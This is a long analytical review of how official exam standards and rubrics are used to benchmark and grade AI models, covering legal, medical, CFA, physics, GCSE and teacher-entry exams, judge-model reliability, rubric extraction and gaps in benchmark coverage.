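Official standards also differ in how far they allow for more than one correct answer. Thailand's bar regulation caps the mark when the conclusion differs from the reference. By contrast, *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, reports that German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points.

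### Exam questions and court cases

Testing the second premise requires giving the same models both exam questions and tasks closer to professional work. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEGALSCOPE* with 28 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

The exam half has 861 questions, of which 603 are American and the rest Chinese, British and Australian. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 4 against a reference answer. An answer gets 4 if it covers the decisive points and reaches a compatible conclusion, and 3 if it is essentially correct but incomplete.

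The other half comes from 56 anonymised Chinese judgments, which the researchers divided into 138 legal issues. For each issue, the model must argue once for the court's decision and once against it, which makes 276 tasks. The judge gives three separate marks from 0 to 4:

- *citation relevance*, for choosing law that bears on the issue
- *constraint extraction*, for keeping to the assigned side and the facts supplied
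- *argument validity*, for a conclusion that follows from the law and the facts

In one case, a patient suing for malpractice wanted a new expert appraisal and the court refused. Qwen3 235B was in favor of the refusal. Its answer cited a suitable rule and was reasonably well argued, but it also included a claim that the experts had reviewed electrocardiograms and outpatient records, which the case summary never mentioned. The answer got scores of 4, 1 and 3. Their average, multiplied by 25, gives a mark of 66.7 out of 100, which is more than a lawyer who had made up evidence would deserve.

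The models averaged 72.6 on the exams and 73.0 on the cases. These averages don't show whether the cases were harder, because the two halves use different rubrics and the researchers adjusted the case rubric as they went. On one set of 200 case answers, their first version gave an average of 76.8, a stricter one 56.3 and the final one 71.3. The choice of version could therefore have made the cases look easier than the exams or much harder.

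Rankings don't depend on whether one scale is more generous overall. The correlation between exam and case scores was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. With only 28 models, the uncertainty is wide, from 0.56 to 0.93. The exams are good at separating weak models from strong ones but much worse at ordering the strong ones. Llama 3.1 8B came last in both halves, with 45.6 and 31.6. Among the 14 models with the best exam scores, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.25, although some drop is normal when scores are close together.

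| Model | Exams (rank) | Cases (rank) | Cases, marked by lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 88.0 (1st) | 92.8 (1st) | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.2 (3rd) | 73.3 (joint 15th) | 81.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.8 (joint 10th) | 83.1 (3rd) | 80.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 74.4 (joint 12th) | 81.7 (6th) | 72.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 (joint 12th) | 71.5 (20th) | 70.8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scores higher than GLM-5.3 on the exam but lower on the cases. The two versions of Grok also differ on the cases, despite having similar exam scores. But when two practising lawyers marked the answers to ten of the 276 tasks (last column), they put Gemini slightly ahead of GLM. They also put it ahead of GPT-5.5 High, which belongs to the same family as the judge model. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the judge, though ten tasks are too few to settle the order.

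The exam answers and the cases were marked under different rubrics, which limits what we can conclude from comparing them. Grok 4.5 beat Grok 4.3 on the cases by 14.9 points for citation relevance, 11.2 for argument and 4.3 for keeping to the constraints. Real cases may demand a skill that the exams don't, or the exam questions may demand it too but a single mark for agreement with the reference answer doesn't show it. To find out, the researchers would have to mark both sets of answers under both rubrics.

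They would also need exam questions and cases about the same areas of law in the same country. Most of the exam questions are American, and all the cases are Chinese. Scores on the Chinese exam questions alone predicted the case scores no better than scores on the full set did, with a correlation of 0.79.

Even the case tasks differ from legal practice. The model gets a short, edited summary, is not allowed to search for anything, and writes two paragraphs. A lawyer would have a thick file with contradictory documents and could look up the statute.

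### The same cases with and without a statute book

NitiBench+ comes closer to isolating one working condition. Its answers receive what Akarajaradwong and colleagues call a Bar-standard score, based on the Thai Bar Council's scale, which has tiers for conclusion and reasoning. However, all 1,670 items come from decisions of three Thai courts, not from the council's exam papers, and the court's own verdict and reasoning serve as the reference answer. Three judge models mark each answer out of 10, and the median is used.

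The benchmark applies an exam standard outside the exam. Its scores can't show whether a model would pass the bar, because no candidates sat these questions and a model selected the cases for difficulty. The facts are also tidier than those a lawyer works with, since the court had already established them.

Models answered the same 500 items from memory, then with a tool for searching the law in force at the time, and then with the relevant sections supplied.

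| Model | From memory | With search | With the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 5.36 | 6.14 | 6.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.79 | 5.97 | 6.67 |
| Muse Ember | 3.97 | 6.03 | 6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

GPT-6.1 Terra beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by more than a point and a half when both answer from memory, as in a closed-book exam, but DeepSeek is slightly ahead when both can search a statute book, as in a law office. The questions and the rubric are the same, so the change comes from the working conditions. A closed-book exam would therefore be a poor guide for a firm that planned to give its model a search tool.

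Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with access to the tool because it never used it. In open-book exams for people, examiners hardly need to consider whether candidates will consult the book.

Even when given the sections, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in only 72 to 92% of their answers. Failures of memory and search therefore can't explain all the lost marks. The models also have trouble applying the law to the facts, a skill bar exams are meant to test.

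### Passing the CFA exams

In finance, models have scored near the top of the scale. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested models on 980 questions from mock papers for all three levels of the qualification. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% at Level I, and GPT-5 got 94.3% at Level II. At Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on multiple-choice questions, with 86.4%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on written answers, with 92.0%.

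All six recent reasoning models passed every level by the thresholds used in earlier studies. The Level III threshold was an average of 63% across the two formats. GPT-5 scored 75.0% and 71.8% when it reasoned step by step, averaging 73.4%.

These results are good evidence that the models know the CFA curriculum. Patel and colleagues go further and conclude that the models exceed the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts. But they didn't test any analysts or have the models do any of an analyst's work, so their conclusion depends on all three premises.

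The second premise looks especially weak here. A multiple-choice question comes with all the necessary figures and three possible answers, one of them correct. An analyst valuing a company has to decide which figures to look for, whether to trust them and when to stop looking.

The written answers at Level III are closer to this kind of work, but another model, o4-mini, marked them against a preparation company's rubric. Gemini 3.0 Pro's mark for written answers rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it was prompted to reason step by step. Patel and colleagues caution that o4-mini may have given higher marks partly because the answers were longer.

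A high total exam score can hide a weakness that matters at work. The best models made almost no errors in quantitative methods, but at Level II they got about 17 to 21% of the ethics questions wrong. An employer might worry more about those ethics errors than about the marks the models lost in economics.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark released in 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects of the kind that clients pay people to do, and measures whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. Unlike the CFA exams, it tests finished work. But the difference between a model's scores on the two doesn't measure the gap between exams and practice, because the projects include work such as video and product design, which finance exams aren't meant to cover, and a single project can take a person many hours. A model could fail at animation and still be a good analyst. A fair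 comparison would use paid projects in investment analysis and have clients or senior analysts decide whether they would accept the results.

### What a mark implies about a model

When a person passes a bar exam, we infer much more than the examiners checked. We assume that somebody who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can also read a long document, notice when a question makes no sense and avoid citing laws that don't exist. This is reasonable because these abilities usually go together in people, but they may not in models.

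Early evidence came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nagl cites a re-evaluation of its American bar exam result that put it at about the 62nd percentile of human candidates overall, but only the 42nd on the essays. An employer relying on the overall result would have overestimated the quality of its written analysis.

NitiBench+ checked whether the sections that models cited from memory existed. For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, 53.0% did not. Across all 33 models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that isn't in the statute book. A law graduate might well misremember a section number, but would be unlikely to keep inventing whole laws.

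The overall mark does not reliably show how often a model invents citations. Answering from memory, OpenThaiGPT 8B scored lower than Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (0.95 against 1.23) but invented a much smaller share of its citations (23.8%). The highest-scoring models invented almost no citations, and Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. This assumption about human candidates therefore seems to hold for the strongest models, though establishing that required checking their citations.

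Explanations can mislead in a similar way. In the test with shuffled video frames, one team's system got the full order right only 3% of the time, compared with 63% for the winner. But its written explanations scored 0.74 for similarity to the reference explanations, close to the winner's 0.79. The similarity measure is crude, and text that merely covers the right topic can score well on it. A busy examiner can also give such text too much credit, and might reasonably take a student's fluent explanation as a sign that they know the procedure.

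The clinical scenarios support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The three models met 80 to 90% of the criteria that clinicians considered trivial and only 32 to 42% of those they considered critical. A well-organised plan from a doctor would be some evidence of sound judgement. However, only ten criteria were in the trivial group, the researchers kept only scenarios on which the models did poorly, and no doctors answered the scenarios for comparison. Doctors might have found the critical criteria difficult too.

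### In defence of exam standards

A defender of official rubrics can accept most of this criticism but reply that it asks too much of an exam. A licensing exam certifies a minimum standard. The Leeds exam, for instance, is set at the level of a new doctor about to enter further training. Passing it does not imply that the new doctor is as good as a consultant, so it is not a serious flaw if a consultant's shortcuts earn no marks on the checklist.

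A minimum standard is also useful for models. A model that can't pass a bar exam is unlikely to be a good lawyer, which fits the LegalScope results, where the models with the lowest exam scores also did badly on cases. But this defence doesn't support as much as people usually want to claim. A pass means that a new doctor is ready to work under supervision. By the same reasoning, a model's pass would at most support using it for work that a qualified person checks.

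Practitioners also often disagree about what practice needs. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists frequently disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, partly because they trained in different places. Nagl describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 law scripts without a points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. If a benchmark replaced the official standard with one experienced lawyer's opinion, its results would depend heavily on the choice of lawyer.

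Another advantage of an official rubric is that outsiders can examine it. Homer and colleagues could work out how the weights affected borderline students because the weights were written down, and a Japanese hospital could find the British criteria in a clinical rubric and object to them. If an unnamed expert gives one answer 7 out of 10 and another 5 without explanation, outsiders have no criteria or weights to check. Nagl recommends grading against a written rubric for this reason, and reports that in another German study a points scheme narrowed the spread between markers from 5.25 points to 2.94.

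The best evidence against this part of the defence comes from JudgmentBench, a study Nagl also discusses. Practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. When they chose the better of two answers without explaining why, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended one. When they scored the answers with rubrics, the correlation was only 0.15.

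The study has two weaknesses as a test of official rubrics. The researchers created the levels of quality by instructing a model to write better or worse answers, which may have made the differences unusually easy to notice, and nobody had first checked the rubrics against graded answers. Even so, a benchmark builder who uses an official rubric could borrow the method. Practitioners could compare a sample of the models' answers in pairs, without seeing the marks. Where they preferred the answer with the lower mark, the builder could look for the criteria responsible.

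## What changes when a rubric is extracted and applied by a model

Before a benchmark builder blames an official criterion for a strange mark, it is worth checking whether the judge model was using that criterion at all. Three standards can come apart here:

- the written rubric that the exam board publishes
- the tacit standard that its examiners apply
- the extracted rubric, which is the version the benchmark gives to its judge model

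Suppose a mark scheme gives one mark each for "oxygen" and "photosynthesis", and the examiners agree at standardisation to accept a correct description of photosynthesis as well as the word. The mark scheme PDF doesn't include that agreement, so a benchmark builder working from it extracts two criteria, "names oxygen" and "names photosynthesis". If a candidate writes that plants give off oxygen when they use light to make sugar, the examiners award two marks, but a model judge that correctly applies the extracted criteria as written awards only one.

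### Turning an official answer into criteria

The two Brazilian universities behind BLUEX v2 publish expected answers but no criteria that a program can use. Santos and colleagues gave each question and its official answer to Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model from the company Maritaca AI. Sabiá-4 split the answer into criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. All the criteria for a subquestion count equally, so an answer that meets m of k criteria gets

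score = 10 × m / k

Their illustration asks about the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP provides the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. This becomes three criteria:

1. ATP provides energy for the process.
2. The answer mentions that the cross-bridges detach.
3. The answer names actin and myosin.

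An answer that describes ATP as an energy source and names both proteins, but leaves out the detachment, scores 10 × 2/3 = 6.67.

That is a generous mark for an answer that lacks the central idea, and it depends on how the model divided the sentence into criteria. The same answer would score 5 if the second and third criteria were merged into "the cross-bridges between actin and myosin detach", and 0 if the whole sentence were a single criterion. A biology examiner could defend any of these marks, but the choice among them came from Sabiá-4, not from the universities.

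Sabiá-4 also judges the answers, and it is one of the 21 models tested. Santos and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and explain that Maritaca AI, where some of them work, provided the computing credits. Sabiá-4 could misread an official answer when writing the criteria, repeat the mistake when taking the test, and then mark it correct as the judge. It could also score answers phrased like its own more generously. Basing the criteria on official answers reduces the first risk but does little about the second.

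To check the judge, Sabiá-4, two people marked five models' answers to 11 subquestions, which gave 200 verdicts on individual criteria. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts, and with the judge on 89.5% and 87.0%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 between the two people, and 0.69 and 0.64 between each of them and the judge. The judge's most common error was to count a criterion as met when the people didn't.

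Santos and colleagues saw no sign that the judge favoured any family of models. But 200 verdicts is only 40 per model, too few to detect a bias of several percentage points. Sabiá-4 scored 8.60 and the fifth-placed model 8.83, so a bias worth 2.3% of the available credit would have closed the gap.

A study from Taiwan suggests that model judges do not always favour their own answers when they have an official standard to follow. Lin had models from two families mark their own and each other's exam answers against extracted rubrics. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, even though a larger model from Luna's family had extracted the rubrics.

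A more serious limitation of the Brazilian check is that the two people used Sabiá-4's criteria. They tested whether the judge applied the extracted rubric as a person would, but not whether the rubric was a fair version of the universities' standard. Testing that would require examiners from the universities to mark the same answers in their usual way.

### Which parts of a rubric the judge needs

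Lin's study tests how much a judge model relies on each part of a rubric. It uses ANY-TO-BENCH, a tool that turns exam documents into a benchmark, and 24 written questions from Taiwan's national exams. Luna and Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, produced six sets of answers. Lin added a set of official answers and a set of blank ones. The same six model configurations then each marked all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 grades (24 × 8 × 6 × 3).

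Lin measures consistency with the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient. In simplified form,

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from judges and chance)

A low reliability coefficient can mean that the judges disagree a lot or that the answers hardly differ. If the variance between answers is 9 and the variance from judges and chance is 1, reliability is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the variance between answers is only 1, the same disagreement between judges gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. On six questions for which the boards had published at most a reference answer, reliability was 0.466, compared with about 0.95 on questions with detailed rubrics. The judges disagreed by similar amounts on both sets, but they gave nearly every answer to the six questions the same mark.

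Lin then took the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics, removed parts of the rubrics and had the same judges mark the same answers again. This added 1,152 grades.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Also removing the official answer sharply reduced reliability and raised the scores by 7.4% of full marks.

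Without the official answer, a judge has to solve the question before it can mark a response. The judges could apparently do this on a mathematics question and one civics question, because their marks separated the writers as well as they had with the official answer. On questions where the judges could only check a response against the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of its size when that answer was removed.

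The finding applies mainly to questions with a short official answer that already contains most of what the criteria say, so it does not show that criteria never matter. Only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the writers. Three others were essays for which the boards release no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with nothing to mark against. On those essays, the six writers' marks stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judge had.

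Marking can also be consistent without being valid, that is, without reflecting the ability the exam is supposed to measure. If every judge gave one mark per 50 words, the scores would be perfectly reliable but would measure length. Lin's two extra sets of answers rule out failures this crude. The empty set got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. But no human examiner marked any of the answers, so the study can't show whether an answer the judges gave 60% would get 60% from a Taiwanese examiner.

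### Calculations and short answers

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) compared judge models with examiners on a much larger scale. GCSEs are the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers by real students to 328 questions. The questions come from mock papers by Medly AI, the company where the researchers work, not official papers.

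Each model received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with an image of any handwriting, and returned a mark with little or no reasoning beforehand. Fox and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiner with examiner |
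|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A model can agree with the examiners more than they agree with each other without understanding the essay better than either of them. If one examiner gives an essay 18 marks, the other 22, and the model 20, the model is two marks from each examiner, while they are four marks apart. A model whose marks tend to fall between the examiners' marks will do well on this comparison.

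The advantage can also be compared with what an error-free marker would achieve. If each examiner's mark were a shared standard plus independent error, and the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.65, an error-free marker would have a correlation of √0.65, or about 0.81, with each examiner. Weighted kappa isn't quite a correlation, but the calculation suggests that 0.75 in English still leaves room for improvement.

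The GCSE models had correct mark schemes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the reference solution is wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 1,151 questions from GCSE and A-level physics papers and university textbooks, and three people at Durham University set the reference marks by majority vote. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1.

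Without a solution to consult, the average of the five models' marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks. Giving the models the correct solution reduced the error to 8.3%, compared with 5.1% for an individual human marker. Giving them a deliberately false solution, such as one with the sign flipped or the number ten times too large, raised the error to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks.

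This makes extraction mistakes serious. A judge model given the key for the wrong variant of a Vietnamese exam paper may reject correct answers to questions it could have solved itself. Benchmark builders could catch many such errors by having a strong model answer the questions without the key, then checking each disagreement with the key by hand.

A correct solution doesn't prevent every error either. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none, and the solution reduced this to two. But the number of fully correct answers that all five marked zero rose from nine to 12. One such question asks how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The solution gives 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. Examiners would normally have a tacit standard for how much rounding to accept, which a benchmark builder can make explicit by adding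 a tolerance to the extracted rubric.

### Essays

Yeadon and colleagues also had the five models mark 55 scripts from a Durham physics course, each containing five essays of about 300 words. Five experienced markers had given the scripts an average of roughly 66 out of 100. The models marked the scripts under three conditions: with no guidance, with a mark scheme listing relevant course content, and with the scheme plus five marked sample scripts.

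| Guidance | Mean mark from the models | Average distance from the human mark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Mark scheme | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Mark scheme and samples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The last two columns use the average of the five models' marks. Rank correlation is 1 if the models and the people put the scripts in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

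The mark scheme didn't help the models distinguish better essays from worse ones. The sample scripts brought the models' marks much closer to the human marks, but the ranking was still close to random. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse gets the average and spread exactly right but puts the essays in reverse order. The sample scripts seem to have taught the models which marks are usual at Durham, but not which essays deserve them.

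The human markers barely agreed on the order of the essays either. The rank correlation between pairs of markers averaged 0.054, so there was hardly any stable order for a model to reproduce. Their marks also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and they marked in steps of five. We therefore can't tell from this study whether models are bad at judging physics essays or whether these essays were too similar to rank.

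The GCSE results suggest that models can do better when examiners agree more. The English mark schemes describe several levels of performance, the students came from the full range of attainment, and the two examiners reached a kappa of 0.65. But this evidence is limited to 899 answers to eight questions. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B, were noticeably harsh markers, so replacing one judge model with another could lower the score of every model being tested.

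Models can agree well with human markers without a written scheme. In a third Durham test, three of the models marked 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5 with only a short description of the scale. Their rank correlations with the human markers were between 0.84 and 0.91. Sensible axes, units and labels are easy to see, and the plots varied widely in quality. For an essay on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, a marker has to weigh accuracy against argument and style, and a list of course topics gives no guidance on how to do that.

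### Legal answers

For legal essays, the reference answer fixes the conclusion and the relevant law, but examiners still have to judge the reasoning. Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied the marking of both parts in the Thai bar exam. Three examiners trained by the Bar Council and 26 judge models marked the same 15 answers, using the same question, grading regulation and reference answer.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The three examiners scored only 0.36, while the three models the researchers studied more closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored 0.77. On two of the three questions, however, both groups scored 0.75. The whole difference came from the other question, about whether a company has to pay a seller for refrigerators.

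Three candidates correctly concluded that the company had to pay, but didn't cite the section on good faith, which is decisive in the reference answer. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
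| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A considered reasoning that omitted the decisive section unusable, while B and C considered it good but incomplete. All three had applied the written rule, so their disagreement came from their unwritten standards. A candidate who made this omission in all ten questions of a session would get about 70 out of 100 from B and pass, but only 10 or 20 from A.

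Of the 26 judge models, 22 gave these three answers an average of at least 5 out of 10, close to the view of B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's view, and on just two of the three answers. If a builder chose the judge that agreed best with the examiners' average, the benchmark would reflect the majority view even though no one had decided it was right. High agreement between judge models would then hide a real disagreement in the profession. These figures are uncertain, however, because they rest on only 15 answers, and the interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

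The researchers also withheld parts of the instructions from the three models. Without the regulation, their agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and without the reference answer it fell to 0.47. The reference answer mattered most, as in Taiwan, but here the marking rule mattered too, probably because a legal reference answer doesn't show how many marks to give a correct conclusion with weak reasoning. For many short answers in geography or chemistry, a marker with the official answer has much less to decide.

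The Thai results also qualify Lin's conclusion that cheap judges mark as well as expensive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini noted faults in the reasoning but still gave high marks because the conclusions were correct. Yet Haiku was among the least biased markers of GCSE English essays. A builder who has checked a judge on one exam can't assume it will work on another.

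In Poland, the official examiners marked answers written by AI models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the 2025 exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models answered 50 multiple-choice questions and wrote a judgment in a fictional case, under the same time limits as the human candidates. All three could search a collection of statutes, commentary and earlier decisions, but none passed the written part.

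GPT-4o also marked the written judgments, using eight criteria that the researchers took from the examining committee's documents. The use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts carried 30 points each, the structure of the judgment 20, and the wording of the ruling 10. Four criteria for language and style together carried the remaining 10. GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the committee's, and Karp and colleagues conclude that a model can't replace an independent examiner for this task.

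The criteria and weights were close to the committee's own, so they probably aren't the main problem. But the researchers describe giving GPT-4o only the criteria, scoring instructions and the candidate's text, with no reference judgment. To award the 30 points for legal provisions, it had to know which provisions existed and applied. GPT-4.1, a later model, got only 72% on the multiple-choice questions when answering from memory. Lin's results suggest that a judge does poorly in this position. However, a test with one older judge and a single case can't show how newer judges would do with a reference judgment.

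*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 questions from the exam's writing test. Each model answered every question with three different prompts, which produced 189 answers. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked them. The average was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 points a real candidate needs to avoid failing automatically, and 162 of the answers fell into the lowest category.

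The study didn't test a judge model, but its expert marks would be useful for testing one. However, only one expert marked each subject, so nobody can tell whether the low average marks in civil law, between 0.7 and 18.3, reflect poor answers or a severe marker.

The study also shows why a model grading legal answers needs access to the real precedents as well as a list of criteria. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent in the 189 answers and found that 295 of the 441 mentions of precedents were false. A model that can't check precedents could accept a fluent argument based on an invented case as meeting a criterion such as "supports the conclusion with precedent".

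### Criteria that contain several requirements

Extraction can also change marks depending on how it handles "or" and "and". Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied this in *Are We Grading Properly?*, using rubrics that physicians had written for medical benchmarks. Some criteria in these rubrics bundle several requirements. An answer earns the points for some bundles by meeting at least one requirement, and for others only by meeting all of them. The researchers split each bundle into separate criteria with equal shares of the points, then had the same judge mark the same answers again.

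Take a criterion worth 6 points that covers three warning signs, and an answer that mentions one of them:

| Wording of the criterion | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 6 | 2 |
| All of the three | 0 | 2 |

Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one" bundles and raise them for "all" bundles. This happened on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria. In conversations with an "at least one" bundle, scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the judge and the answering model. In those with an "all" bundle, they rose by 18.9 points. A judge that had simply become stricter or more lenient would have moved both in the same direction.

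Across the whole benchmark, the effects partly cancelled out. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle, the scores of the six models they compared fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one judge and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another. The models' ranking did not change under either judge. On another benchmark, where many of the bundles were penalties, splitting mostly raised scores, because an answer with one of three listed faults incurred only a third of the penalty.

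Splitting bundled requirements into separate criteria, as Dixit and Hosseini recommend, can be wrong for a rubric extracted from an exam. One physics question in the Durham study asks for a way to make a fair comparison between a hot water bottle and a heated seed pack, and its solution gives one mark for "any one from" a list. If the list had five suggestions and a model turned them into five equal criteria, a pupil with one good suggestion would get 0.2 marks instead of 1. The extracted rubric should keep the board's decision that one suggestion is enough.

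Such an error would matter even if the models' ranking stayed the same. If the pass mark is 50 and a change in the criteria lowers a model's score from 51 to 49, the model no longer passes, though its rank is unchanged. Its percentile among human candidates would also be wrong, as with proportional credit in Vietnam.

A builder can avoid much of this by giving the judge the official answer word for word, along with the board's weights and any instructions about alternative answers. If a model has to write the criteria, people who have marked the exam could mark a sample of answers without seeing those criteria. If their marks differ from the judge's, they can mark the same answers again using the extracted criteria. The extraction is at fault if their new marks match the judge's, and the judge is at fault if their new marks stay close to their original ones.

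## What the questions and the criteria leave out

A judge model could apply an official rubric exactly as the board's examiners would, and the score could still mislead. A weakness lowers the score only if some question brings it out and some criterion penalises it. Coverage can be incomplete in three ways:

- *Subjects, languages and countries.* The questions may come from only part of a field, or from one part of the world.
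- *Task formats.* The questions may ask for only some kinds of work, such as choosing an option but not holding a conversation.
- *Errors within an answer.* The criteria may penalise some mistakes and ignore others.

A benchmark can be wide in one of these respects and narrow in another. Suppose three teams each build a benchmark of pharmacists' advice.

| Team | Subjects and countries | Task formats | Errors that cost marks |
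|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 medicines, three countries | Multiple choice | Choosing a wrong option |
| East | Paracetamol, one country | Written advice, conversation, measuring out a dose | Leaving out a listed point |
| South | Paracetamol, one country | Written advice | Leaving out a listed point, or any false statement |

A model that knows every standard dose might still tell a customer who drinks heavily that paracetamol carries no special risk. It could get full marks on North's benchmark, and also on East's if none of the listed points mentions alcohol. In that case, it would lose marks only on South's benchmark, which covers just one medicine, one country and one format.

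The first two kinds of coverage are part of what test designers call *content validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what a test measures. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes checking this by holding an ability fixed, varying one facet of it, and seeing whether the benchmark still has relevant questions. For a teaching benchmark, the ability could be lesson planning and the facet could be the country. Someone still has to decide which facets matter, and a school inspector and a software company may disagree.

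A more automatic method starts from the concepts that a language model represents internally. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) applied this method to ten benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B. Most concepts had little coverage and 314 (1%) had none, while discussion of Manchester football teams was among the ten best covered. In AGIEval, a set of questions from admission and qualification exams, one missing concept was the need to assess evidence thoroughly and objectively. The concepts came from one small model, and another model decided which gaps were relevant. The findings are therefore a rough guide, offering suggestions for a benchmark builder to check by hand.

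### Three countries, unevenly covered

EDU 1.0, the benchmark of teacher-entry exams, covers an unusually wide range of subjects and countries. It has 20 subjects and draws on the American Praxis tests, China's national teacher qualification exam, and recruitment exams for a network of Indian government schools.

| Country | Closed questions | Written, interview and demonstration tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
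| United States | 1,786 | 117 | 1,903 |
| China | 3,660 | 1,028 | 4,688 |
| India | 3,421 | 0 | 3,421 |
| All | 8,867 | 1,145 | 10,012 |

Questions from one country would have been nearly enough to rank the 36 model configurations that Li and colleagues tested, because the rankings from any two countries correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. But individual models can have weaknesses that only one country's questions reveal. Qwen3.6 27B ranked second on the American questions, which come from the Praxis, and eighth on the Indian ones. On the Indian language questions it scored 82.0%, compared with 98.8% for the best of the three leading systems. A school in Delhi would want to know this but could not learn it from the Praxis questions.

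The recruitment exams in the Indian part contain only closed questions, so a high Indian score is no evidence that a model can write a lesson plan for an Indian class. This also makes countries hard to compare. If a model does better in China than in India, the cause could be the curriculum, the language, or the written answers that more than a fifth of the Chinese tasks require. Separate scores for closed questions in each country would rule out the last explanation.

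Entry to teaching also involves more than exams. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 40 economies in which nearly half require a written exam, but more than eight in ten require supervised teaching practice. Exam papers don't cover that practice, no matter how many countries they come from.

### From the classroom to the page

At the interview stage of the Chinese exam, candidates prepare a lesson, answer structured questions, teach a demonstration lesson and respond to follow-up questions. EDU 1.0 includes interview and demonstration tasks, but only as text. The judges mark interviews on the four parts of the official standard that they can assess from text, which are worth 40 points. They mark demonstrations on the lesson's objectives, organisation, explanations and adaptation to learners.

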